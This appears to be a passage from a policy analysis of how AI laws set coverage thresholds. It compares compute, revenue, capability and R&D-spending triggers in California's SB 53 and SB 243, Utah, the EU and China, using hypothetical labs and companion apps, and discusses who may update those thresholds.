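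SB 53 uses an "and" rule for its heavier duties, which apply only to developers that meet both the 10^26-operation compute condition and the condition of more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that meets only the compute condition must publish what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls a "high-level transparency report" when it releases a model. The report covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include a risk assessment. If the laboratory's revenue were $400 million, it would not have to publish anything about the lab model before release or send the state its internal assessments.

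The legislature said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". But it acknowledged in the law's findings that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this may require further legislation.

Utah's bill required child protection plans only from companies that met SB 53's two conditions and two more about the chatbot itself. The large companion app has enough users, but the bill would not cover it because its owner has trained no frontier model. If the laboratory bought the app, and minors were likely to use it, the bill would cover it even though the app itself had not changed. Utah's House passed a separate companion-chatbot bill by 68 votes to 1, but the Senate did not pass it, according to Ungovr, a site that tracks AI laws.

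The EU's systemic-risk class uses an "or" rule, since a model can enter it through high-impact capabilities or through designation by the Commission. For designation, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII together and no single one is decisive, so the annex is neither an "and" rule nor an "or" rule. This lets the Commission deal with unusual cases, but a provider can't work out the result in advance.

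China's assessment rule is a pure "or" rule, since any one of its triggers is enough to require an assessment. Provincial authorities can also order one, so they could require a second assessment from the small companion app while it still had 60,000 users.

A regulator can apply two measures in sequence, using a cheap one to decide which models face a costly one. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 200 models are dangerous and a thorough test costs $200,000 per model, so testing them all would cost $40 million. A compute filter selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and testing those costs $8 million. If the tests identify eight of the nine, the regulator finds eight of the 10 dangerous models for a fifth of the cost of testing every model.

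But the heaviest duties apply only to models that pass the filter and then show dangerous abilities, so the sequence works as an "and" rule. Dangerous models that the filter screens out never get tested. The filter should therefore be low enough to let some harmless models through, because the test can then clear them.

### Matching the threshold to the aim

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a threshold reflect the aim of the rule by default. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they can use test results. If they worry about disruption from a widely used product, they can look at its impact after release.

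This explains why some combinations work badly. SB 53's revenue condition lowers compliance costs but doesn't help identify dangerous models. Utah's use of a compute condition for child protection was a worse mismatch.

Bommasani and colleagues find test results and impact promising but accept that both have practical problems, and they advise against using training compute alone.

In response, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, propose using compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations as the second measure, because evaluations are more closely tied to risk and should stay useful for longer. They accept that using more compute at the time of use improves a model's performance, but argue that among models given the same amount, those with more training compute still tend to do better. This is a good reason to start with compute, though it doesn't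 help with a model that has learned from a stronger one.

Under Arnold and Bernardo's approach, a regulator would test the lab model and the general chatbot's model but neither companion app. That sequence suits a law about cyberattacks or weapons but would be wrong for one about emotional dependence, and they stress that different policies need different criteria.

They also suggest alternatives to moving a threshold that burdens a particular group. A law can exclude the group, give it lighter duties, use separate definitions for separate duties, or let companies apply for an exemption. A model might qualify for an exemption if it had been in use for months without materially contributing to the risk. This could work for common harms, but a few months without incident are weak evidence about rare disasters, and an unreleased lab model can't build up such a record.

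Exclusions can also work against a law's aim. Arnold and Bernardo mention that legislators might consider excluding small businesses and some low-cost chatbots. In a companion chatbot law, either exclusion could exempt the small companion app.

### Duties based on a developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would attach duties to the company instead of the model. Their sample wording uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, covering any developer that spent more than that on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

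One of their reasons is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. A rule based on assessing each model separately could miss this.

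Another reason is that developers constantly modify and combine models, which makes it hard to say when a new one begins. A company-wide rule could require disclosures at regular intervals and after major decisions, without settling that question. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. US law, by contrast, regulates medicines product by product, and a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later.

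They also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. This is a problem for Arnold and Bernardo's second stage. A compute filter reduces the problem by making the tests compulsory, but a developer can still test badly.

If the laboratory spends more than $1 billion a year, the spending rule covers it before it finishes training the lab model. But training that model would cost only about $350 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so a laboratory with few other projects could stay below the threshold. The companion apps' owners would almost certainly be exempt. The open model behind the apps cost about $4.2 million to train at the same prices, so its developer could pay for more than 200 such runs before reaching $1 billion.

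Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries. They point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

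A threshold based on AI research spending avoids some of the problems that Bommasani and colleagues see in generic company-size rules. They noted in 2025 that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look relatively small by measures such as number of employees. Research spending is a better measure than staff or total revenue because it leaves out a supermarket chain that is only trying out a chatbot, and catches a start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money before it has any sales. SB 53's revenue condition would exempt that start-up from the heavier duties. A spending threshold still misses a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

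A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training one model above 10^26 FLOP could bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. SB 53 partly does this, since the framework it requires from large developers must cover internal governance and security as well as test results.

### Small companies and small regulators

A fixed cost is much heavier for a small company. If a set of duties costs $50,000 a year whatever the size of the service, that is less than two cents per user for the large companion app but 83 cents for the small one. Exempting the small app saves its owner the money but leaves its heavy users without protection. Lighter duties are a better compromise. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that smaller companies might have to report but not run the same evaluations. China's rules similarly require staff and technical measures that suit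 a service's type, scale and users.

Regulators also have limited staff, which is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main arguments for a high spending threshold. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten US companies were developing frontier systems, few enough for a small agency to know well. A definition like SB 243's could cover a great many apps, most of them unknown to regulators.

App stores and users can do some of the enforcement instead of regulators. In China, app stores must check that a human-like AI service has completed its assessment before they list it, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). This reaches small apps with little effort, though the law firm thinks the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China. SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever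 is greater. These lawsuits take none of a regulator's time, but they help only after someone has been hurt.

Small regulators also need figures they can use. As enacted in 2025, SB 243 requires companies to tell the state each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports may not include the number of users. If the small companion app made 600 referrals and the large one 6,000, the large app would look ten times worse in the reports, even though its referral rate would be 0.2% of users, compared with 1% for the small app. China's assessments do include the number of users.

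### Who may change the numbers

Arnold and Bernardo think that updating the threshold is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because any threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed almost no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a spending threshold needs to be changed less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right, although a company's spending can still grow quickly.

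The European Commission can change the EU threshold on its own through a delegated act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It can propose new definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can adopt them.

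The law lists what the department must consider, including similar thresholds elsewhere, how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. The list doesn't include how well a threshold tracks risk. The department can still consider this because it must also take account of scientific literature, but the listed criteria favour thresholds that are easy to use over those that are good proxies for risk.

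Giving an agency more power makes updates faster, but Arnold and Bernardo identify three problems: companies can't plan if the rules keep changing, the agency may extend a law far beyond its purpose, and it may lack the expertise to choose a good threshold. They recommend reviews on a fixed schedule, public consultation, and enough staff and data for whoever makes the decision. They would also have the law state its purpose, for example by limiting future updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower a compute threshold to catch a more efficient frontier model, but couldn't use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots.

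A US federal agency would need especially clear powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Courts also now expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses both changes. If Congress wanted an agency to be able to replace compute with another metric, as well as change the threshold, Congress would be safest saying so in the law. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and could change as models do.
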